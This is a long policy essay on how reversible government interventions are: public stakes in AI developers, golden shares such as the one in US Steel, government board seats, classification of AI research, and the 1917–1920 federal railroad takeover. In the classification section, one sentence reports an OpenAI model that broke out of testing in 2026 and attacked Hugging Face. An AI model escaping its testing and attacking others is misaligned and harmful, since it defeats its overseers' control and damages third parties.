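OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed that leading American AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund. Rai's *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake*, citing a *Financial Times* report of July 2026, says Altman had discussed the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Bernie Sanders. It was unclear whether other companies would agree. Eastern Eye adds that Altman first raised the proposal with the administration in early 2025 and that it would probably need approval from Congress.

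The proposed model for an AI fund is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays every resident an annual dividend. The dividend would make an AI fund hard to end. In 1999 Alaska's politicians asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and more than four-fifths voted no. Americans who received a yearly payment from AI companies would probably defend it just as firmly. However, the Alaskan fund holds many different investments, and an AI fund could gradually do the same. Selling its OpenAI shares and buying others would end the government's stake in that developer without ending the payments. Giving the shares themselves to citizens would end the government's shareholding more completely.

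Sanders supported public stakes in technology companies well before Altman's proposal. In 2022 he tried to make chipmakers give the Treasury warrants or shares in exchange for CHIPS Act grants, and in August 2025 he backed the Intel deal, arguing that taxpayers deserved a return. If a fund for AI shares had supporters in both parties, a change of president would be less likely to end it.

Trump said in June 2026 that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies, and *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on the possibility that month. Asked on 23 November about a government stake in Nvidia, he said, "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued" (*Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*, IBTimes UK, 2026). He also told the *New York Post* that it was "probably not too late" (*‘Maybe I should do it’*, Mint,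 2026). CBS News, citing Semafor, reported in December that he was weighing the idea again. No deal with OpenAI or Nvidia appears to have followed.

Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend", in which the government would tax the AI sector and pay the proceeds to Americans. To end the policy, the government would not have to sell any shares, but Congress would have to repeal the tax and disappoint the people receiving the money.

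### The state as regulator and owner

The main objection to all these stakes is that the government also regulates the companies it would own. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by CBS News, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. In June 2026, Lutnick's department in effect shut off Anthropic's best models for over two weeks. If the government had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI at the time, it would have held shares in the company most likely to gain customers. Even if Lutnick had acted purely on security grounds, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt his motives.

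The government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so supporters of public stakes can fairly argue that another 5 per cent would add little to its financial interest in the sector as a whole. But a shareholding also gives the government a reason to favour one developer over another. Taxation gives it little reason to do so, because it taxes all companies and its revenue changes little when a customer moves between American developers. Altman's plan for equal percentages from every leading company would reduce this incentive for favouritism, but it would not help start-ups outside the fund and might make the government more reluctant to regulate the whole group.

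A small stake can also give a government more influence than the contract provides. Before Intel's August offering, Tan telephoned Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Intel's summary of the agreement mentions no government veto over new shares. Tan may have called out of courtesy, as chief executives often do with a large investor, but the government also decides Intel's export licences.

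### The five questions

The Commerce Secretary can end the Intel stake by selling it through banks. The president could tell him to sell, Congress could require it, and the Delaware court could cancel the shares. A public fund created by statute would probably need Congress to wind it up. Selling all the Intel shares would take perhaps three to six months after the decision. Selling a stake in an unlisted developer could take years, depending on when it went public.

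To sell a stake, the government pays bank fees and usually accepts a discount on the market price. It also gives up future gains, and officials risk blame whether the price later rises or falls. Those who benefit from keeping the stake include officials, who can point to its profits, citizens, if they receive a dividend from it, and the company, if it gets political protection in return. Other shareholders may also benefit from that protection, although the government's stake diluted their holdings.

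Selling the government's stake in Intel would not undo the dilution of other shareholders or revive the grant agreement that the stake replaced. MP Materials would keep its price guarantee if the government sold its shares in the company. Companies would also know that a president can ask for a tenth of their shares and get it, which would affect how they negotiated with the next president.

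## Golden shares and government board seats

The US government could sell its Intel shares to other investors. In US Steel, however, it holds a golden share, a single share that pays no dividend but lets the government veto certain company decisions. According to media reports cited by the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell or transfer this share.

### How a golden share works

A company creates a golden share by amending its charter, the basic legal document that an American company files with the state where it is incorporated. The amendment provides for one special share and lists the decisions that need the holder's written consent. The list usually includes amending the charter, so the other shareholders can't remove the vetoes on their own.

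A golden share ends only when it reaches an expiry date set in the company's charter, the holder agrees to cancel it, a court strikes it down, or a legislature changes the law.

### What the US Steel share covers

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June on condition that the companies signed a national security agreement, which included the golden share. The White House order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, makes the takeover legal only while they comply with that agreement. Nippon would therefore risk its whole purchase by repudiating the share.

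Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, reproduces the vetoes from the charter filed in June 2025. The main ones are below.

| Decision that needs the government's consent | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
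| Reducing or delaying promised investment | No date |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | No date |
| Buying a competing American business | No date |
| Pricing spot sales more than 15 per cent below a market index, averaged over six months | No date |
| Amending the charter | No date |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the share "perpetual", but the vetoes that matter most to steelworkers expire. After June 2035, the government would still have a say over the company's name, acquisitions and prices, but not over plant closures. The veto on investment cuts will also matter less over time, because Nippon is due to spend most of the promised $11 billion by 2028.

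The companies and the government have not published the full security agreement. The charter allows amendments without separate consent where Article XII of that agreement provides for them, so the agreement may contain an unpublished way to end the share.

### Who holds the vetoes

US Steel's charter names Trump personally. While he is president, he or someone he designates gives or refuses consent. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments do. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but the AP's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) points out that the wording is specific to Trump.

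This probably makes little difference to how easily the government can give up the share. Stephen Heifetz, a former official in the foreign-investment review process, told S&P Global that the agencies ultimately report to the president. A later president who wanted to cancel the share could tell both departments to agree and replace a secretary who refused.

In a November 2025 letter to US Steel, Trump designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce under secretary, to exercise the vetoes (Trump, 2025). The letter refers to a later version of the charter than the one Techdirt quotes, so some of the terms may have changed.

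### Granite City

The government used the share within three months. Fortune (2025) reported that in early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November, although it planned to keep paying them. Lutnick then told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and US Steel backed down. The White House statement quoted by Transport Topics calls the intervention a "threat" to use the share, so Trump may never have had to issue a formal veto.

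The Granite City veto expires in June 2027. US Steel will then be able to close the plant without the government's consent, unless the government finds another way to pressure the company.

### Why a government keeps a golden share

The US government could raise billions of dollars by selling its Intel stake, but it would get no money for giving up its golden share in US Steel. Keeping the golden share also costs nothing, because the government has no money invested in the company to lose. Officials can leave the veto it carries unused on one decision and still have it for the next, so they will nearly always see some advantage in keeping it.

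A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, counts this flexibility in favour of golden shares. An ordinary security agreement sets fixed prohibitions, whereas the holder of a golden share can hear the company's case and allow a particular decision. This benefits the company while the share exists, but it also gives officials a reason never to give up the share, since they can always tell themselves that they will use it sensibly.

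The share does have a political drawback, because an official who can stop a plant closure will be blamed for any closure he allows. At Granite City, the prospect of blame seems more likely to have encouraged the government to use its veto, though in principle it might persuade a government to give the veto up.

The same reasoning would apply to a golden share in an AI developer, which might let the government veto the release of model weights, the sale of the company or the construction of data centres abroad. Officials would find it especially hard to say that such a veto would never be useful again.

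### British golden shares with and without end dates

British governments created many golden shares in the 1980s and early 1990s, when they sold state-owned companies to private investors. The government could usually require the company to redeem the share at its face value of £1.

Some golden shares had expiry dates. When the British government sold the carmaker Jaguar in 1984, it used a golden share to stop any investor from owning more than 15 per cent before the end of 1990. Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, and that October the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that he would lift the restriction early if the shareholders agreed. Ford bought the company for about £1.6 billion.

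The golden shares in the twelve regional electricity companies of England and Wales expired in March 1995, and by the middle of 1997 other companies had bought eleven of them. The American utility Southern Company bought one of the first, South Western Electricity, within months of the expiry. In 1996 Southern also became interested in National Power, a large electricity generator whose golden share had no end date. Ministers said they would use the share to block a takeover, and Southern did not buy the company.

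Governments have sometimes given up open-ended shares voluntarily. In 1997, the British government gave up its golden share in the telephone company BT, 13 years after it first sold shares in the company. But it still holds the golden shares it created about four decades ago in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, mainly to keep the companies under British control.

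Expiry dates clearly helped, because in 1995 the restrictions could end without ministers deciding anything. But the comparison exaggerates their effect. Ministers presumably chose expiry dates for companies whose eventual sale to foreigners they could accept, and would have been more likely to give up those shares anyway. They had much stronger reasons to keep control of companies that build fighter aircraft and submarine reactors.

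### The European rulings

Several European governments lost golden shares in court. The European Union's treaties forbid most restrictions on investment between member states, unless a government can justify them on grounds such as public security. In June 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. Investors needed the government's approval before buying large holdings, and the rules did not specify precisely when it would refuse.

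On the same day, the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the powers they gave the government were narrow and clearly limited. The Belgian minister could object to a company's decision only after it was made, within a short deadline and to protect the country's energy supply, and he had to give reasons that a court could review.

The British case concerned BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports. Its charter barred any investor from holding more than 15 per cent of the votes, and the government's golden share let it veto the sale of certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary provisions of private company law and applied equally to investors of all nationalities. In May 2003, just over two years after the European Commission brought the case, the court rejected this argument. It held that the government had created the restrictions as a public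 authority and that they discouraged investors from other member states. Britain had not tried to justify them as necessary for the public interest.

The government gave up the share, and in 2006 a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA. As with the electricity companies, ending the golden share was far easier than reversing the takeover would have been.

### Could an American court or Congress end the US Steel share?

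The European court could overrule national governments because they had signed binding treaties. No equivalent treaty limits what the US government may demand from a foreign buyer, and American courts have much less room to intervene. Under the statute on foreign investment, courts cannot review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. They can review the terms of a security agreement, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company can challenge the process as unfair. But the *Harvard Law Review* comment concludes that a challenge to the US Steel share would probably fail.

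Lawsuits also seem unlikely. The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”* raised the prospect of shareholder suits, but Nippon now owns all of US Steel's ordinary shares and has good reason to protect its purchase. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* argues more generally that companies that formally consent to a government stake, even under pressure, are unlikely to challenge it in court afterwards.

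The statute requires officials to review security agreements periodically, and to end or amend them if the threat no longer requires them. Under Trump's February 2025 investment policy, such agreements should generally consist of actions a company can complete within a set time. Four months later, his administration obtained a golden share with no end date. Because officials decide whether a threat remains, the duty to review is unlikely to force them to give up the share. Congress could force them to give it up by passing a law.

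This statute covers only foreign investment, so the government could not use it to demand a golden share in an AI developer unless a foreign investor wanted to buy into the company. Even then, as Lawfare notes, the company could abandon the deal rather than grant the share.

### The government's seat on US Steel's board

A director takes part in all of a board's work, including matters the government cannot veto, but has only one vote. The golden share entitles the government to appoint one US Steel director. The board had seven members in July 2025, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025), so the other directors could normally outvote the government's appointee.

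Trump filled the seat in his November letter with David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, which helps large investors deal with the government. Shapiro serves as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise, so the president can remove him with another letter. Nippon generally can't remove him without cause, because Delaware law, which governs US Steel, leaves that decision to the shareholder entitled to elect him.

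Removing Shapiro would only leave the seat vacant. To abolish the seat, the government and the company would have to amend the charter, or Congress would have to intervene.

### Whom a government director serves

Under Delaware law, a director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whoever appointed him. Directors of a wholly owned subsidiary normally run it for the benefit of the parent, which for US Steel is Nippon. Shapiro could therefore face a conflict between what Nippon needs and what his superiors at Commerce want. The charter or the unpublished security agreement may address this.

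The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests that a golden share obliges the company to act loyally in the government's interest as a shareholder. This seems too strong, because directors owe their duties to shareholders as a group, and the government has no financial interest in US Steel for them to protect. US Steel kept Granite City open because the government could veto its closure, and that veto works without any duty of loyalty.

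Congress did not clearly resolve this conflict when it created Comsat, a private company, in 1962 to run international satellite communications. The president appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent, and shareholders elected the rest. His appointees served staggered three-year terms and stayed until their successors took office. The act gave them the same vote as other directors but stated no separate duty to the government. In 1964 President Johnson chose the chairman of General Motors, the head of the country's main trade union federation and the president of the University of California. As prominent private citizens, they had less reason than Shapiro to follow a department's instructions.

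A president could replace Comsat's directors as their terms ended but could not abolish their seats, because Congress had written the seats into law. Congress repealed that provision more than 37 years later, in March 2000, in a law that also allowed Lockheed Martin to buy the company.

### Information that a director takes away

Directors see confidential budgets, plans and legal advice. Delaware judges have held that an investor with a representative on the board is generally entitled to the same information as that director. At an AI developer, that information could include test results for unreleased models, security weaknesses and the lowest price the company would accept for a government contract.

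The company can limit what the government's director learns by sending some matters to a committee that excludes him, especially when it is negotiating with the government. It can also hold him to a duty of confidentiality after he leaves the board. But he would still remember what he had learned, and if he later helped to decide the company's export licence applications, the company could not easily tell whether he was relying on that knowledge.

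### Does influence depend on the size of the holding?

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that even a minority stake gives a government powerful control "regardless of the equity percentage" when officials also have political influence over the company. It uses "golden share" loosely to include ordinary minority holdings, such as the 5 per cent of OpenAI that the company has offered the government. Unlike the holder of a golden share, an ordinary shareholder with 5 per cent has no veto.

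The US Steel case supports the argument, since the government stopped a plant closure with a share that had no economic value. But another of R Street's examples suggests that the size of a government's holding does matter. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault temporarily from 15 to almost 20 per cent so that it could defeat a proposal on voting rights.

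Intel is a better test because the government took a large stake but no board seat. The chief executive's call to Lutnick before the August share sale supports R Street's claim that a government can have influence without formal control. However, the Trump administration had enough influence to obtain the stake before it owned any shares, and it would still control Intel's export licences if it sold its stake.

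R Street is probably right that the size of a government's stake is a poor guide to its influence, at least when the government has other ways to put pressure on the company. In that case, selling the shares may not end the influence. At US Steel, by contrast, cancelling the golden share would remove the specific power that kept the Granite City plant open.

### The five questions

A government that holds a golden share can cancel it with little more than a signature and a charter amendment. A reluctant government may keep the share for decades, and the European court case over BAA's took more than two years. Cancelling the share costs the government almost no money, but ministers lose a veto and may be blamed for what the company does next. Workers at protected plants want to keep the share, and managers who fear a takeover may too. Investments made to satisfy the government will outlast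 the share, and if the company changes owners after the cancellation, that change will probably not be reversed.

**Board seat.** The president can remove the government's director at US Steel in a day, but only a charter amendment or an act of Congress can abolish the seat. Neither costs much money, but officials benefit from the information they receive, and the company may value a director who can speak for it in Washington. After the director leaves, the government keeps what he learned about the company's plans, although that knowledge will lose much of its value as the plans go out of date.

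## Classification of AI research

Even people with a security clearance may see classified information only if they need it for their work, and anyone who discloses it without permission can lose their job or go to prison. As far as is publicly known, the US government has not classified the main research of any frontier AI developer, and it would struggle to do so under current law because most of that research belongs to private companies. If Congress changed the law, officials could keep AI work secret for decades by putting off the decision to release it.

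### Four legal routes to secrecy

Most classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and still appears to be in force. According to the text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, an official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe. The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. This excludes model weights and training methods that a company developed for itself. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear link to national security.

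A developer can bring some of its work under the order by signing a contract for secret work. These contracts specify what staff must protect and often require the government's approval before anyone publishes. If a developer trained a special version of its model on classified documents, officials would presumably classify that version's weights, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. The ordinary commercial version would stay outside the order.

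The Atomic Energy Act reaches much further than the executive order. It covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and its use to generate energy. Such data are "restricted data", secret from the moment someone creates them, without any official having to classify them. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that this applies even to academics and to work the government doesn't own. The Energy Department has classified privately developed technology under the act at least twice, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy. One case was SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

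Ordinary AI methods are not nuclear data, but a model that could explain how to build a nuclear bomb might fall under the Atomic Energy Act. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that such a model could be communicating restricted data even if it had pieced the instructions together from public sources. No court seems to have ruled on this. The argument would apply only to models that can give such instructions.

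The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). These secrecy orders can cover private inventions in which the government has no stake, so they could cover a private training method, but only if the developer applied for a patent on it. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping their methods as trade secrets, and they do not normally patent weights.

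### What a new law would need

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has standing authority to classify private AI research. The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise any agency power over questions of major economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, and it has no provision for restricting publication. Congress would therefore have to pass a new statute, and the Atomic Energy Act is the obvious model.

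Such a statute would run into constitutional protections for free speech. Courts presume that a ban on publication is unlawful unless the government shows that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In March 1979 a federal judge found that the government had met this standard and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. In September a newspaper published similar material, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

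Classifying weights would probably be easier to defend in court than classifying methods. Mark and Scher compare weights to machine code, which people use to instruct computers, not to exchange ideas. Researchers write, read and discuss training algorithms, so courts are more likely to treat them as speech.

Mark and Scher also thought in 2025 that the government would lack hard evidence of the danger. It now has more evidence. Leicht's *Locked Down* cites the OpenAI model that broke out of testing in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But a judge might well see a large gap between a computer break-in and a hydrogen bomb, especially if the paper the government wanted to suppress was only remotely connected to such an attack.

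### Proposals to make frontier AI secret

Calls for a secret AI programme date back to at least 2024, when a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse records. Mark and Scher's paper is the most detailed legal treatment of classification since then. They call classifying research a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI but do not argue that it should take priority over other measures. No bill to classify private AI research appears to be before Congress.

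The Trump administration has classified part of its testing of AI models. The president's June order on voluntary model reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer that received classified results could not publish them, but could still publish its own tests of the model.

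In August the White House decided not to publish the voluntary framework either. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) fears that this secrecy could become permanent. She accepts that test methods may need to stay secret but wants officials to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as they have long done for computing hardware and encryption. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is more relaxed about the secrecy, arguing that the government mainly wants early notice of new capabilities, including some it might use in its own cyber operations. That aim would justify hiding test results, but not the rules that developers are supposed to follow.

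In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) predicts that AI will split permanently into commercial and classified branches with different data and rules. The government has begun to buy separate models for secret work, but that does not mean the split will be permanent. The classified models of 2026 are largely adapted from commercial ones, so the two branches still depend on each other.

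### Who can declassify, and when

The official who classified the information can declassify it, and so can that official's successor or supervisor. Agency heads can delegate the power to others. A company working under contract cannot declassify its own results, but its staff can challenge the classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Members of the public can also ask for a review of a particular document.

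The 2009 order requires officials to set an end date when they classify something. If they cannot identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, which they can raise to 25. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If an official had classified their paper that year, it would have stayed secret until 2027 under the default term, or until 2042 under a 25-year term.

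Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the 25th year after their creation, even if nobody has reviewed them. A record created in 2026 would therefore be declassified at the end of 2051. An agency head can exempt information in nine categories, including weapons of mass destruction, American codes, and advanced technology used in a US weapon system. Most exempt records must be declassified after 50 years. Key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction and the identities of human sources can stay classified longer, and agencies can seek further extensions in extraordinary cases.

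Research on AI for weapons or codebreaking might well qualify for an exemption from the 25-year limit on secrecy. Much ordinary laboratory work might never reach that limit, because an agency can destroy records that lack permanent historical value without ever declassifying them. The limit also does not apply to restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act, which stay secret until the government decides to release them. If Congress copied that act for AI, the research it covered would have no time limit unless Congress added one.

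### Why officials delay release

An official can release a secret document later but cannot take it back once it is released. The official may also be blamed if a rival uses the document, while the researchers who would have benefited from it don't know what they are missing. Each year's review presents the same choice, so a cautious official can postpone release indefinitely without ever deciding to keep the document secret permanently.

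The 2009 order is meant to correct for this. It bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need, and it penalizes improper classification as well as leaks. It also allows agencies to reclassify released information, but only if they can recover it without attracting undue attention, which would be nearly impossible for a paper on the internet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reported that the department had asked Congress for power to return some nuclear weapons information to the restricted data category. The U.S. Code now allows this, though people who have already learned the information would still know it.

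Patent secrecy orders show how rarely officials end secrecy when they can renew it instead. Each order lasts a year, and the government can renew it without limit. The figures below come from the Patent Office, via the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
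| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

In 2024 the government rescinded 40 of the 6,155 orders in force at the start of the year, or 0.65 per cent. If every order had that chance of ending each year, about 94 per cent would still be in force after ten years ((1 − 0.0065)^10). In 2018 the government rescinded 77 orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but even at that rate about 87 per cent would last a decade. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent total of 6,543, which fits the trend but is not an official figure.

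These numbers probably overstate the harm. Many of the inventions have military uses, and some old orders may remain in force because nobody wants the invention any more. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders in these five years, and they can sometimes get an order lifted quickly. In 1978 the government imposed an order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

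### The opening of nuclear technology after 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, control of American nuclear technology. Private companies could not own reactors or nuclear fuel, and they could see secret data only with the commission's permission. By the early 1950s American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and Britain and the Soviet Union were already building them.

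President Eisenhower signed a new act on 30 August 1954. It let companies own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel. Previously, the commission could declassify data only if release would not harm national security, but the act relaxed this test to no "undue risk". Companies could also apply for permits to read restricted data that were useful for civilian work. The Energy Department still has rules for such permits, and under the version in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, it waives its claim to inventions that result from this access.

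In August 1955, American scientists presented a large amount of previously secret reactor research at a United Nations conference in Geneva. General Electric's small Vallecitos plant in California began supplying electricity in October 1957. The first large plant built with private money, Dresden in Illinois, entered service in 1960. Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, ten years after the act. The government kept weapon designs and most uranium enrichment technology secret throughout.

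The companies that had worked inside the secret programme had a long head start. General Electric and Westinghouse had run nuclear laboratories for the government, and they later supplied most American power reactors. Westinghouse's main design grew out of its work on reactors for navy ships. The private industry that the 1954 act created might have developed differently if every company had been able to read the research from the beginning. An AI developer with cleared staff and access to secret results could gain a similar advantage over its competitors.

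### What declassification does not restore

A classified project must choose staff who can get a security clearance. Investigators examine each applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which often takes months. Non-citizens are generally ineligible, which matters a lot in AI because many researchers at American laboratories were born abroad. Export rules can already restrict what some non-citizens see, but classification would exclude even permanent residents. The company also needs a clearance, and may have to limit foreign investors' influence to get one.

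Researchers who leave may not come back when the secrecy ends. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his clearance in June 1954. The Energy Department voided that decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death.

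Secret programmes also divide research into compartments, so one group cannot see what another has found. When officials lift the secrecy, researchers still have to work out which experiments others have already done. Some of the work will have lost its value by then. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. American academics independently discovered and published the main ideas in 1976 and 1977. By the time GCHQ revealed its work in 1997, others had built an industry on those ideas.

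Buildings last even longer. A developer that had put its computers in a guarded site with no internet connection would have to adapt the site to serve ordinary customers or build another.

### Whether AI research could stay secret

Supporters of classification can reasonably answer that governments don't have to release everything at once. After 1954, the US opened reactor research while keeping bomb designs closed. Secrecy has also worked when it protected a result that rivals could not easily reproduce. Mark and Scher describe how US physicists chose in 1940 not to publish a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

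AI methods would be much harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons research. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials, while many people can test an AI idea on rented computers. Researchers move between companies and can explain a useful training technique in one conversation. Model weights are easier to guard because they are large files that a developer can restrict access to, but they go out of date within a year or two.

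Under the 2009 order, information stays classified even after someone discloses it without permission. Cleared staff at an American laboratory could therefore be barred from discussing a method that their Chinese competitors used openly. Secrecy would then slow only the United States, and would continue to do so until officials declassified the method.

### The five questions

The agency that classified the information can declassify it, and the president can order it to do so. Only Congress can repeal a secrecy law such as the Atomic Energy Act. An agency can declassify a single document in a day, but if no one decides to release it early, it normally stays secret for ten to 25 years, and some exempt information stays secret for more than 50. After the Atomic Energy Act passed, nuclear power companies waited eight years for Congress to change it and about six more for the first large private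 plant.

Reviewing documents for declassification is slow and expensive because cleared staff have to check them for details that remain sensitive. Officials also risk blame for whatever they release. Intelligence agencies, cleared contractors and developers with access to results that their rivals cannot read all benefit from keeping AI research secret. By the time the research is declassified, foreign researchers may have settled elsewhere, and the companies that worked inside the secret programme will keep their lead for years afterwards.

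## Wartime takeovers of railroads and industry, and their return

The US government took over and ran railroads, telephone companies, factories and mines in the first half of the twentieth century, mostly around the two world wars. It gave nearly all of them back, often within weeks or months. In the largest case, it ran the railroads for 26 months and returned them on 1 March 1920, although the officials in charge and the railroad unions had wanted it to keep them longer.

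### The takeover of December 1917

By November 1917 the railroads were short about 158,000 freight cars, according to Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. War supplies had jammed the Atlantic ports, and empty cars were not returning to where they were needed. Railroad executives had tried to run the lines as one system, but antitrust law limited their cooperation. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, had also refused them a rate increase.

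On 26 December President Wilson announced that the government would take control of the railroads two days later, under a 1916 army funding act that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. His Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became director general of railroads and at first worked through the companies' own presidents.

The railroads' owners kept legal title. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 (U.S. Congress, 1918) allowed the government to pay each company, every year, up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years would get at most $10 million a year, whatever its lines earned under federal control. The government kept any surplus and bore any loss, starting with a fund of $500 million. It promised to return each railroad in substantially as good repair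 as when it took over, and it could charge the company for improvements. A company that disputed its payment could go to a board of referees and then to court, and could draw up to 90 per cent of the estimated amount while it waited.

Section 14 of the act let federal control of the railroads continue during the war and for a reasonable time afterwards, up to 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty (U.S. Congress, 1918). The president could return all the railroads earlier if he thought it desirable. Congress described the act as emergency legislation that did not prejudge future policy on railroad ownership.

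### Federal operation and its cost

The act suspended the antitrust laws and let McAdoo's agency approve new rates without lengthy ICC hearings, according to Financial History (2024). McAdoo raised freight rates by at least a quarter, and wages rose too. His agency ordered about 1,850 locomotives to standard designs and about 100,000 freight cars. Burns reports that the railroads carried only about 1.8 per cent more freight in 1918 than in the record year of 1917, but with fewer train-miles.

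The higher rates did not cover the costs. According to Time magazine, a later director general, James C. Davis, estimated for President Coolidge that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months, or about $43 million a month. This is weak evidence of bad management, because wages and prices were rising quickly and the government could have charged shippers more. The companies also claimed $768 million for maintenance they thought the government had neglected, though such a claim is an opening position and doesn't measure the damage.

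### McAdoo, the unions and the owners

In December 1918, a month after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control by five years, to January 1924. According to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, he argued that the railroads had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 under wartime authority, but that with the fighting over, the government needed the companies' cooperation for a comprehensive programme. McAdoo thought 21 months was too short to plan and carry out such a programme. Walker Hines, who succeeded him in January 1919, also wanted five years, partly to test how well a unified system worked in peacetime.

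The railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership. Railroad workers had won higher pay under federal control and had good reason to doubt that private owners would be as generous. The unions' lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy out the owners with public bonds and lease the railroads to a new corporation. The public, the managers and the other employees would each choose a third of its directors, and employees would share any surplus with the government.

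The owners wanted their railroads back, but not under the regulations of 1917. They argued that regulators had held rates down for years while costs rose, leaving the companies unable to invest. Because wages were now much higher, they feared that an immediate handover under the old law would bankrupt many companies. An association of holders of railroad securities asked Congress for rates that would provide a return of 6 per cent.

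Wilson told Congress in December 1918 that he had no solution of his own for the railroads, though he thought it would be wrong to return to the old conditions unchanged. Wilson (1919) promised in a message of 20 May 1919 to return the railroads at the end of the year. Congress had not finished its new railroad law by then, and *Railroads Go Back March 1* (1919), a front-page report in a Portland newspaper, gives this as the reason he postponed the return by two months. Congress completed the law two days before the new date.

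### Why the railroads went back

Legal title probably mattered most. The owners had never lost it, so nobody had to find a buyer or agree on a price. In his proclamation of 24 December, Wilson (1919) restored the railroads to "the possession and control of their respective owners". The companies still had shareholders, boards and experienced managers to take them back. Supporters of the Plumb Plan, by contrast, had to persuade Congress to spend billions of dollars buying an industry that the government was already running at a loss.

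The payment formula also helped, because it gave owners an income during federal control and let the two sides settle most arguments about money after the handover. Those settlements took years. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the Railroad Administration continued after March 1920 to settle its accounts, and Time reported that its books were still open under Coolidge, who took office in August 1923.

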